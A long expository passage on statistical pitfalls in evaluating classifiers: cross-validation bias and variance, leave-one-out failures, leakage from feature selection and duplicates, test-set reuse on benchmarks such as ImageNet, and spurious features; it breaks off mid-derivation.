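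In *k*-fold cross-validation, each of the *k* classifiers is trained on less data than the final one. With 20 patients, two folds leave 10 for training, five folds leave 16, and ten folds leave 18. Since classifiers usually improve with more data, cross-validation tends to underestimate the final classifier's performance.

Kohavi measured this bias by running two methods, the decision-tree program C4.5 and naive Bayes, over half a million times. He drew small training samples from datasets of more than 500 examples and used the many remaining examples to measure roughly the true accuracy. The estimates were clearly too low with two folds and often with five, reasonable with ten, and almost unbiased with 20. Stratifying the folds, so that each has about the same proportion of every class as the whole dataset, reduced the bias further. On one dataset, it raised the two-fold estimate by 7 points.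 Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between classifiers, even when there is enough computing power for more folds.

The bias can also be optimistic. On one dataset, naive Bayes lost more than 4 points of accuracy as its training sample grew, so testing classifiers trained on less data would overestimate the final classifier's accuracy.

How much this bias matters depends on the number of features. According to *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021), the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* if the number of features stays fixed, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison. If the number of features grows in proportion to *n*, as it might when a hospital measures more things about more patients, the bias of a method that uses all of them may not disappear. Using more folds reduces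 the bias in either case.

### When leaving one out gives 0%

Leave-one-out, which uses as many folds as possible to reduce the bias, can badly misestimate the accuracy of even a very simple method. The majority-class rule ignores the features and assigns everyone the class that is more common in the training data. In a population where half the people are ill, it is right 50% of the time, whichever class it picks.

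The clinic has ten ill patients and ten healthy ones. When it leaves out an ill patient, nine ill and ten healthy ones remain, so the rule predicts "healthy" and is wrong. When it leaves out a healthy patient, the rule predicts "ill" and is also wrong. The leave-one-out accuracy is 0 out of 20.

Kohavi describes this failure with a dataset of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. The same rule also scores 0% here, instead of the expected third. Every fold gives the same score, so the standard deviation across the folds is zero, and anyone using it to judge precision would conclude that the estimate is exact.

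Leave-one-out is still unbiased here, meaning that its average score over many clinics is correct. If each diagnosis is a coin toss, 17.6% of clinics with 20 patients have a ten–ten tie and get a score of 0%. In every other clinic, removing one patient can't change which class is more common, so the score equals the share of the larger class, which is at least 55% and averages 60.7%. Averaged over all clinics, the score is exactly 50%.

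Stratified folds solve the problem for the balanced clinic. If each fold contains one ill and one healthy patient, the training data always contain nine of each. The rule then gets one of the two held-out patients right however it breaks the tie, so it scores 50%.

Ordinary classifiers show a milder version of the same effect. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) starts from the average label in the training data. In the clinic, counting ill as 1 and healthy as 0, this average is 9/19 when the left-out patient is ill and 10/19 when the patient is healthy. A classifier that outputs this average as its score for the left-out patient scores every ill patient lower than every healthy one, so its leave-one-out AUC is 0. Outputting the negative of the average gives an AUC of 1, though neither classifier uses any information about the patients.

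Real classifiers come close to doing this when the features have little predictive value, because their scores then stay near the training average. Austin and colleagues generated datasets in which both features and labels were random, so a fair test should give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged 0.23, while random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour method both averaged 0.48. The training average shifts very little in a large dataset, but the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and even a tiny shift is enough to reverse that order.

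Their remedy is to also remove a random training example from the class opposite to the left-out example's. Every training set in the clinic then contains nine ill and nine healthy patients. This brought the average for logistic regression on random data back to about 0.5. On 49 real datasets, it raised the median AUC of penalised logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several of these datasets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, and none had an AUC below 0.4 after the correction.

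Austin and colleagues found smaller changes when they reanalysed published medical classifiers. For example, the AUC for predicting premature birth from vaginal bacteria rose from 0.692 to 0.697. A higher AUC on real data doesn't by itself prove that the new estimate is better, because nobody knows the true AUC. The evidence that it is better comes from the random data, where the true AUC is known to be 0.5.

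### Why the error margin is too narrow

People often calculate a margin of error for cross-validated accuracy with the formula for a held-out set, replacing *m* with *n*. That formula assumes independent results, but in cross-validation each patient used to test one classifier has also helped to train all the others, and in ten-fold cross-validation any two training sets share eight-ninths of their examples. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a blog post on ways to make results look better than they are, lists this mistake and advises reviewers to reject papers that make it.

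Three quantities determine the true variance. Let *v* be the variance of the result for one example, *c*₁ the covariance between two results in the same fold, and *c*₂ the covariance between two results in different folds. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together, and is zero for independent ones. The variance of the cross-validated score is

$$\frac{1}{n}v+\frac{n/k-1}{n}c_1+\frac{n-n/k}{n}c_2$$

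The usual formula keeps only the first term. The other two can matter even when the dependence is very weak, because there are many pairs of examples. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.01, the true variance for 90 examples is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89 times the usual estimate.

A better formula would have to estimate *c*₁ and *c*₂ from the data. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula can give an unbiased estimate of the variance for every population.

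Formulas built from squares and products of the individual results show the difficulty. Let μ be the expected result for one example. The average square has expected value *v* + μ². The average product of two results has expected value *c*₁ + μ² within a fold and *c*₂ + μ² between folds. To reproduce the variance above, a formula must weight these three averages by 1/*n*, (*n*/*k* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *n*/*k*)/*n*. These weights add up to 1, so the formula's expected value is too large by μ². Removing μ² would require an unbiased estimate of it, but the expected product of any two results also includes one of the unknown covariances.

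The theorem means that no adjustment to the output of one cross-validation will give the right variance on average in every case. It may still be possible to find a good estimate by making additional assumptions or training more classifiers than a single cross-validation requires.

### The classifier in hand and the average classifier

A cross-validated score could refer to two different things. If *T* is the training sample and *f*ₜ the classifier that a method builds from it, then

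$$\text{Err}_T=P\big(f_T(X)\ne Y\big),\qquad \text{Err}=E_T\big[\text{Err}_T\big]$$

Err*ₜ* is the error of the classifier trained on the clinic's own 20 patients. Err is the average error of the classifiers that the same method would produce from other samples of 20 patients. A clinic about to use its classifier cares about Err*ₜ*, while a researcher comparing two methods usually cares about Err.

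Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on different samples better than it estimates the error of the particular model trained on the available data. They prove this for least-squares regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, using the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences from the training labels. They assume that the true relation is linear, with independent, normally distributed noise.

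In this model, the noise in the fitted weights is independent of the residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. The fitted model's true error depends only on its weights, and its cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, so for given features the two errors are independent. If the noise produced unusually bad weights, the cross-validated error would not show it. Cross-validation on a different dataset, with the same features but new noise in the labels, would be just as informative about this fitted model.

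The distinction between Err*ₜ* and Err matters most when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of examples. With many examples per feature, every training sample gives nearly the same weights, so the two errors are almost equal. The proof doesn't cover classification, although Bates and colleagues note that earlier researchers had observed only a weak relation between cross-validated error and the error of the fitted model.

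A single held-out set has an advantage here if the clinic keeps the classifier it tested, because the score and its margin then apply to the classifier it will use. If the clinic retrains on all its data after the test, the new classifier is untested. Bates and colleagues show that the margin is then slightly too narrow in their linear model, but they don't consider this a practical concern.

Margins of error calculated from cross-validation can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which were relevant. They set the strength of these four so that the best possible classifier would be wrong 20% of the time, and trained logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to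 be about 1.6 times as wide. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that nominal 95% intervals had only about 55% coverage across 2,047 real datasets.

Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation as a remedy. It sets one fold aside, runs a whole cross-validation on the rest, and compares the resulting estimate with the error on the fold set aside. Repeating this over many random splits shows how far cross-validation typically misses, which determines the width of the interval. In many of their simulations, the new intervals covered the true error about as often as they should, but the method requires training far more classifiers. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) also proposes an estimator for the harder target, the performance of one specific trained model.

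### How many folds to use

Cross-validation was used for decades without a general theory of how the number of folds affects its accuracy. Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, divide its mean squared error into two main parts. The first measures instability, which is how much the true error of the classifiers trained without one fold differs from that of the final classifier. The second is the covariance between folds.

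No number of folds is best for every method. One method for learning linear functions has an error that changes a lot when part of its training data is removed. This instability dominates, so it is best to use as many folds as possible. For the majority-class rule, covariance dominates and fewer folds are better. Three folds are enough to make the mean squared error proportional to 1/*n*, which is the best possible rate.

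Leave-one-out does much worse for this rule, and coin-toss diagnoses show why. If *n* is even and *t* is the probability of an exact tie between the classes, the mean squared error of the leave-one-out score is

$$\frac{1}{4n}+\frac{t}{4}$$

The first term is what *n* independent held-out patients would give. The second comes from the tied clinics that score 0%. The typical error, the square root of this expression, is 24 points with 20 patients, compared with 11 from the first term alone. With 2,000 patients it is 6.8 points, compared with 1.1. Ties become rarer as the clinic grows, but only in proportion to 1/√*n*, while the first term shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the second term makes up a growing share of the total.

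Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, extend this to all methods that choose the rule with the fewest training errors from some set of candidates, except methods that always return the same rule. For any such method and any number of folds, there is a population on which the mean squared error of cross-validation is at least a constant times √*k*/*n*. Roughly, cross-validation on *n* examples is then no more precise than testing on *n*/√*k* independent held-out ones. With ten folds, √*k* stays at about 3 however large *n* is, but it grows without limit if the number of folds increases with the data, as in leave-one-out.

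The 2025 paper also shows that, for any number of folds *k*, there are methods for which the cross-validation estimate has a worst-case mean squared error at least proportional to *k*/*n*. The clinic would get an error of that order by testing on only one fold of *n*/*k* patients, so for these methods the extra training reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

Nachum and colleagues also found errors in published theorems. In a 1997 paper, Michael Kearns and Dana Ron claimed that cross-validation can be accurate only if removing some training data has little effect on a classifier's true error. Nachum and colleagues give a counterexample in which removing the data changes the true error by 25 percentage points on average, yet the cross-validated error is exactly right every time.

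O'Connell and Speiser (2026) find in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that, to a first approximation, the variance of k-fold cross-validation doesn't depend on *k*, and that leave-one-out has the smallest variance under reasonable conditions. The conditions require most of the variance to come from the separate effects of individual examples, with little from effects that depend on several examples jointly. The majority-class rule on coin-toss labels violates this. When it trains on 19 patients, any one patient's diagnosis decides every prediction if the other 18 are split nine to nine, and makes no difference otherwise. The finding is compatible with the √*k*/*n* limit because Nachum and colleagues describe the worst population for a method, while O'Connell and Speiser describe methods that respond smoothly to each additional example.

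O'Connell and Speiser track how much each example contributes to the score, both as a test case and as training data. In k-fold cross-validation, these contributions are equal for all examples. With many independent random splits, some examples end up in the test part more often than others by chance, which adds noise. To a first approximation, k-fold therefore has the smallest variance at a given training size.

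The AUC needs separate treatment because it is computed from pairs of examples. When it is averaged over the folds of ordinary k-fold cross-validation, an ill patient is compared with a healthy one only if both are in the same fold. More folds leave fewer such pairs, so the noise grows with *k*. O'Connell and Speiser recommend schemes that test every pair of an ill and a healthy patient, which in the extreme means leaving out one pair at a time.

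### Repeated splits and small benchmarks

Researchers compare learning methods on shared datasets called benchmarks, many of which are small. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) looked at the most-used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half had fewer than 1,000 examples. Holding out 20% of such a dataset leaves fewer than 200 test examples. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is then at least 5.5 points, which is often more than the difference between competing methods.

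Eve and colleagues measured how much it helps to repeat the random split, retrain each time, and average the scores. The variance of the average over *K* splits is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sigma^2+\frac{K-1}{K}\tau$$

where σ² is the variance of the score from one split and τ the covariance between two splits. More splits eliminate the first term but not τ, which remains because all the splits reuse the same examples. According to an older approximation, τ is σ² times the share of data held out. With 20% held out, repeated splitting could then reduce the variance by a factor of five at most, and most of that reduction would come from the first few splits.

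The measured gains were larger. Eve and colleagues express them as the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an equally precise score. In simulations with 200 splits, the factor ranged from about 5 for a penalised linear method to about 15 for a method using random features. On real data, which included tissue images and text, it reached about 11 after 20 splits. Testing on every example once accounts for a factor of five. Repeated splits can raise the factor further because they test each example with several classifiers, which averages out mistakes that only one of them makes.

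A factor of 11 would shrink a margin of 5.5 points to about 1.7. That margin applies to the average accuracy of the classifiers a method produces, which is what a benchmark is meant to compare. The finding by Bates and colleagues still applies to a clinic that wants to know how accurate the one classifier it will install is.

Comparing two methods on the same splits can also be more precise than measuring either alone. An example that is hard for both lowers both scores, so the difference between them changes little. Kohavi cites the developers of the CART decision-tree program, who noticed in 1984 that cross-validation estimated differences between rules much more accurately than it estimated each rule's error.

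The main drawback of repeated splitting is that it requires training a new classifier for every split, which takes little computing time for a linear classifier on a small table but a great deal for a large neural network. Eve and colleagues therefore propose a statistic, calculated from the first few splits, that partly predicts how much additional splits would help. A researcher can stop once the expected gain no longer justifies the computing time.

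## How information leaks from held-out data into training

Repeated splitting makes a held-out score more precise, but it can't correct a score that is too high because the held-out examples helped to build or choose the classifier. Researchers call this problem leakage. It is usually accidental, as when a programmer chooses features before splitting the data, consults the same test set many times, or overlooks copies of one example on both sides of the split.

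### Choosing features before splitting

The best of the clinic's 1,000 columns of coin tosses typically matches about 17 of the 20 diagnoses. Suppose the programmer finds this column using all 20 patients, deletes the other 999, and then runs ten-fold cross-validation. In every fold, the column matches most of the 18 training patients, so the classifier learns to predict "ill" for a 1 and applies that rule to the two patients left out. Over the ten folds it gets the same 17 patients right, so the cross-validated accuracy of 85% is just the column's original match rate.

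The remedy is to search all 1,000 columns again in each fold, using only the 18 training patients. The selected column will match most of those 18, but its entries for the two left-out patients did not influence the search, so they are still coin tosses and the expected accuracy is 50%. The search will often select different columns in different folds, because cross-validation now tests the whole procedure of searching and training rather than one particular column.

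This mistake once affected prominent results in cancer research. Several groups had reported that the activity of two or three genes was enough to classify tumours almost perfectly. One group had chosen the genes using all its samples and then split the samples at random into training and test sets 200 times. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, pointed out that the choice of genes had already depended on the test samples.

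They reanalysed two public datasets. One had 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes. The other had 72 samples from two types of leukaemia and 7,129 genes. They trained a linear classifier by a classical method, Fisher's discriminant, and added genes one at a time according to the leave-one-out error:

| Dataset | Error when all samples help choose the genes | Error when each fold chooses its own genes |
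|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |

The two columns differ in more than the choice of genes. The low figures come from leave-one-out with three genes, and the higher ones from ten-fold cross-validation, with more than seven genes in the colon case. Even the higher figures are slightly affected by leakage, because Ambroise and McLachlan first cut each dataset to 400 genes to save computing time, and they used all the samples to do it.

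Two further experiments with another linear method, a support vector machine, avoid these complications. The first split the colon samples in half 50 times and kept one half out of the gene selection. The average error on that half was at least 17.5%, however many genes were kept, and ten-fold cross-validation with selection inside the folds gave a similar error.

In the second, they shuffled the colon labels 20 times so that no gene carried any real information. Guessing each class as often as it occurs would then be wrong about 46% of the time. When they selected genes outside the folds, the leave-one-out error was about 10% for eight genes and close to zero for 128. Selecting genes inside the folds raised the estimated error to between 40% and 45%.

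### Nested cross-validation

The best of several cross-validated scores is too high on average, just as the best validation score is. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by repeating the choice of settings inside each fold:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into inner folds, and cross-validate every setting on them.
3. Train a classifier with the winning setting on all the data outside the outer fold.
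4. Test this classifier on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the results.

The programmer must also repeat any feature selection in each inner training set. With ten settings and five folds at both levels, the programmer trains 5 × (10 × 5 + 1) = 255 classifiers. The chosen settings, like the chosen columns, may differ between outer folds. To get a classifier for use, the programmer runs steps 2 and 3 once more on all the data. Bates and colleagues' method of the same name has a similar structure, but its purpose is to widen error margins.

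Roth credits a 2006 paper by Varma and Simon with showing that when cross-validation also chooses the model, it must be nested to give an unbiased estimate of performance. Nesting doesn't remove the smaller bias from training on less data than the final classifier will have.

### The best of many useless classifiers

A shared benchmark may receive thousands of submissions, and people naturally pay most attention to the one with the best test score.

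Suppose *M* classifiers label the *n* examples in a two-class test set by tossing coins. Let *sⱼ* be the score of classifier *j*. For any positive number λ,

$$e^{\lambda E[\max_j (s_j-\frac12)]}\le E\big[e^{\lambda\max_j (s_j-\frac12)}\big]\le\sum_{j=1}^{M}E\big[e^{\lambda (s_j-\frac12)}\big]\le M e^{\lambda^2/8n}$$

The first step holds because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. The third uses the bound on coin tosses from which Hoeffding's inequality follows. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives an upper limit of (ln *M*)/λ + λ/8*n*. This is smallest when λ = √(8*n* ln *M*), so

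$$E[\text{best score}]\le\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 56%, and the actual average for independent classifiers is about 55%. For the clinic's 1,000 columns and 20 patients, the bound is 92% and the actual average is about 85%. Trying more classifiers raises the bound very slowly, to only 58% for a million classifiers on 1,000 examples.

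If people fix *M* classifiers before seeing any scores, the best score exceeds that classifier's true accuracy by at most the same square root, on average. For 1,000 classifiers and 50,000 test images, this limit is only 0.8 percentage points.

### When earlier scores guide later choices

This limit no longer applies when people use earlier scores to design the next classifier. Suppose a competitor submits 1,000 random labellings of a two-class test set with 1,000 examples. Whenever a labelling scores below 50%, the competitor flips every label in it. The adjusted labellings are right about 51.3% of the time on average. A majority vote among them scores about 79% on this test set, although it would be right only half the time on new examples.

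Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in 2015. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that the inflation after *i* submissions can be proportional to √(*i*/*n*), which grows far faster than √(ln *M*/2*n*).

An analyst can produce the same effect through ordinary analysis, without intending to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and wasn't too small in either. The final classifier predicted the label by a vote among the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set. It scored over 63% on both the training and held-out sets, but 50% on fresh data. Using the held-out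 set only to check features found in training was enough to make it unreliable for testing the final classifier.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a held-out set. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. For each submitted classifier, the program does the following:

1. It compares the classifier's training accuracy with its held-out accuracy.
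2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the training and held-out accuracies agree, the analyst learns little about the held-out data except that they agree. If they don't, noise hides the effect of any single held-out example. This use of noise comes from research on protecting people's privacy in published statistics. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set while the answers stay accurate, as long as the number of overfitted submissions grows more slowly than the square of that size.

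Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the simulation. In a second simulation, where 20 of the features were slightly informative, the analyst still found a useful classifier. But both simulations used looser settings than the proof requires. With the constants in the theorem, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, would take about 70 million held-out examples.

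Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule for competitions, called the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a version that reveals a new score only if it is a statistically significant improvement on the participant's previous best, and otherwise repeats that previous best. This would stop the attack with random labellings, since the competitor could no longer tell which labellings scored slightly above 50%.

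### A new test set for ImageNet

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on 10,000 new ones. The new photographs came from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and crowd workers checked the labels as in the original project. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the classifier with the best original score dropped from 83% to 72%. Sampling error could explain about one point of the drop.

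Roth reads the fall as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues think this unlikely because the order of the classifiers hardly changed. The original leader came third on the new images and the original fourth came first, but most classifiers moved very little. A straight line described the relation between the two scores:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{original accuracy}-20.2\%$$

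Each extra point of accuracy on the old test images came with slightly more than one extra point on the new ones. AlexNet, an early neural network, lost 12.5 points on the new images, while the classifier that scored highest on the old images lost 10.7. If researchers had mostly been fitting accidents of the old images, later classifiers should have lost more than earlier ones, since they came after more years of tuning, and the slope of new accuracy against old would be below 1.

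Recht and colleagues instead blame small differences in how people selected the images. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, according to the share of crowd workers who had picked each image as an example of its class:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
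| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed incorrectly labelled images from all three sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. They concede that their data can't exclude the possibility that reuse inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a reason the matched images were harder than intended. Recht and colleagues had shown each image to only about ten workers to estimate how often workers would pick it. Most candidates from Flickr were less clear examples of their class than the images in ImageNet, so a candidate with a high estimate was more likely to have got it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same estimate.

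Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with double-headed ones. Among many fair coins, a few will come up heads ten times in a row and look identical to the double-headed coins until someone tosses them again. The programmer who picked the best column on all 20 patients made the same mistake by using the same noisy measurements to select the column and to check it.

Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to new workers, 40 for each image. The workers picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the ones meant to match them 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point fall remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. If the correction is right, reuse did not cause most of the fall. It could account for some of the remainder, but so could other differences between the image sets.

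### Why reuse often does little harm

Researchers used to expect leakage from held-out data to cause more overfitting than later evidence suggests. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited the competition website Kaggle, where public leaderboard scores were frequently too high compared with scores on a second, unused test set. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

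Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly on five image and text benchmarks. In each run, they trained a network once with each of 30 randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. They then compared the test scores of the setting that did best on the test set and the setting that did best on separate validation data. With eight networks per benchmark and 30 runs of each, they trained 36,000 models.

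Tuning on the test set gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark, but often a small one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the same setting performed best on both sets in nearly half the runs, so tuning on the test set gained nothing in those runs. On a task of recognising paraphrases, this happened in only about 12% of runs. For 20 of the 24 combinations of network and benchmark reported in most detail, the average gain was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

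Fregonara and colleagues also found that rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. They conclude that the practice is fairly harmless if all competitors follow it and report it openly. The comparison with variation between runs is a little too reassuring, though, because random variation averages out over many runs, while the gain from tuning on the test set is never negative. They also drew settings at random, so their experiment doesn't cover a long search in which each score guides the next attempt.

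A hyperparameter search on ordinary validation data can similarly end with a setting that does worse on new data than one that had scored best earlier in the search. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such loss in about 60% of the searches it examined.

Recht and colleagues suggest that the effects are mild because researchers may ignore small improvements, as the Ladder does, and because the networks they train in practice may be too similar to one another to exploit many chance patterns in a test set. The number of classes also matters, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explains. If there are only two classes, learning that a label is wrong reveals the correct one, which is why the competitor could benefit from reversing bad labellings. Ruling out one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes still leaves 999 possibilities.

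### Copies on both sides of the split

A held-out example is no test of generalisation if the classifier trained on a copy of it. The nearest-neighbour rule finds the copy at distance zero and returns its label. If a share *d* of the held-out examples have correctly labelled copies in the training data, and the rule is right about a share *a* of the others, then

$$\text{measured accuracy}=d+(1-d)a$$

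With *a* = 80% and *d* = 10%, the measured accuracy is 82%. The error is much larger when copies are common. Suppose every row of a large table appears twice and the labels come from coin tosses. Five-fold cross-validation puts the copy of a held-out row in the training data about 80% of the time, so the useless rule scores about 90%. Its score rises to 95% with ten folds and 100% with leave-one-out.

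Roth tested this by adding copies of held-out rows to the training data. Naive Bayes and logistic regression benefited least, while decision trees and nearest neighbours generally benefited most. Logistic regression uses the same weights for every row, so it can't easily change its prediction for one row without affecting others. When the share of copies rose from 5% to 30%, the gap in average AUC inflation between a decision tree and logistic regression grew from 0.011 to 0.064.

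Near-copies can leak information just as exact copies do. When one class is rare, programmers often repeat its examples or use SMOTE, which generates new ones by interpolating between similar examples. If they do this before splitting the data, related examples can end up in both the training and held-out sets. On 777 datasets, Roth found almost the same score inflation from SMOTE as from exact copies. However, Roth's account is inconsistent, because another passage says these extra examples did not cross the split.

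Removing exact copies before splitting the data is easy. Near-copies, such as the same photograph at two sizes, require a decision about how similar is too similar, and keeping all versions on the same side of the split may be simplest. Language models have a related problem when their training text contains the questions that researchers later use to test them.

### How much each mistake matters

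Roth's wider aim was to compare different kinds of leakage on the same data. The experiments used 2,047 tables with two classes, mostly from OpenML. Half of these had fewer than about 1,900 rows, and the typical table had 18 features. For each table, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation correctly and then again with one deliberate mistake, keeping the folds and random seed the same. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. The difference in AUC measures the effect of the mistake:

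| Mistake | Average increase in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting a scaler on all the data | 0.000 |
| Choosing features on all the data, with fewer features than rows | 0.001 |
| Choosing features on all the data, with more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Replacing categories by their average label, using all the data | 0.021 |
| Keeping the best of ten configurations on the test data | 0.040 |
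| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 or 0.016 |
| Training on copies of 10% of the test rows, with flexible models | 0.013 to 0.026 |

A scaler subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all features have a similar range. Textbooks warn programmers to calculate the averages and standard deviations from the training data alone. That advice is still correct, and software follows it automatically, but ignoring it made no measurable difference in Roth's tests. None of the other common preparation steps Roth tested, such as removing outliers, raised the AUC by more than 0.005 when they also used held-out data.

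Fitting a scaler on all the data uses the held-out features but not their labels, and a few extra rows barely change an average. Replacing each category with its average label across all the data also uses the held-out labels, and it inflated the AUC much more than scaling did. The inflation from selecting features on all the data depended on the number of candidate features, as the gene studies would suggest, and reached about 0.10 in the worst case.

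The 0.040 figure for choosing among ten configurations is harder to interpret. Roth compared the best of the ten with one picked at random, so the figure includes any real advantage the best one had. Fregonara and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two winners from the same set of trained models.

Roth tries to separate the two effects by treating the gain from choosing a lucky seed as pure noise, and concludes that about 90% of the 0.040 gain is false improvement at the typical table size. But the paper reports very different gains for the best of ten seeds, 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another, and doesn't reconcile them. With the smaller figure, noise would account for less than half of the 0.040. The seed effect almost disappears above 5,000 rows, while the gain from choosing a configuration stays near 0.04 even at 10,000. Roth attributes most of that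 gain to real differences between the configurations.

The ranking of mistakes may not hold outside ordinary tables. Roth didn't test neural networks, images or text. The main experiments also used random folds, which can't reveal leakage between rows from the same person or period. The study is a preprint by a single author who also develops software for preventing these mistakes. Roth used language models as main tools for the analysis and writing, and hasn't yet released the raw results.

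In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan counted 294 papers in 17 scientific fields with results invalidated by leakage. By mid-2024, according to Roth, their continuing survey listed 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on how many papers somebody has checked, so they don't show what share of machine-learning research is wrong.

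## Why training settles on a spurious feature

Even without leakage, the first-digit rule gets a perfect held-out score on the two wards. But the clinic's table also contains temperatures and coughs, which training could have used instead. Training may settle on a spurious feature because that feature predicts the collected labels better than the core features do, or because it is easier to learn than a core feature that predicts them perfectly.

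### A spurious feature that predicts better

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of cow and camel photographs. The core feature, whether a hump is visible, matches the label 90% of the time, and the background matches the label 95% of the time. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 95% figure in its example of cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose also that hump visibility and background are independent given the label, so a camel on grass is as likely to have a visible hump as a camel on sand.

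Write *y* = +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow. Let *c* be +1 if there is a hump and −1 if not, and let *s* be +1 for sand and −1 for grass. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that the animal is a camel:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)}=c\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.20\,c+2.94\,s$$

The most accurate classifier labels a photograph "camel" when this total is positive. A hump on grass gives 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the label is "cow". The background has the larger weight, so it determines the label whenever the two features disagree. They disagree in 14% of the photographs, with the background right in 9.5% and the hump in 4.5%.

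The best classifier for this collection therefore ignores the hump completely:

| Classifier | Collected data, including a random split | Background unrelated to the animal | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the collected data | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Hump only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

"Reversed" means the background matches the label only 5% of the time. Collecting more photographs in the same way wouldn't help, because the weights already describe the whole population.

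More core features would help. Suppose we add a second one, also right 90% of the time and independent of the others given the label. When the two core features agree, they contribute 4.39 and outweigh the background, so the best classifier is a majority vote of the three features. It is right 98% of the time on the collected data, 90% where the background is unrelated to the animal, and 82% where the background is reversed.

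### The easier feature comes first

In many tasks one core feature determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that, given the hair colour, the person's sex adds no information about the label.

Training produces classifiers that use spurious features. To measure this, researchers group the examples by label and spurious feature, so that blond men, for example, form one group. They then find the classifier's accuracy in the group where it does worst, called worst-group accuracy. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard training on CelebA gives an average accuracy of 95.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%.

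Puli and colleagues reproduced the problem with a linear classifier and artificial data. Each label *y* is +1 or −1, and the core feature equals the label. The spurious feature is +10 or −10, and its sign matches the label's in 90% of the examples. We can call the other 10% exceptions. The remaining 298 features are random noise.

Gradient descent changes each weight by a small multiple of an average over the training examples. If *f* is the classifier's score for an example, that example contributes

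$$\frac{y\,x_i}{1+e^{yf}}$$

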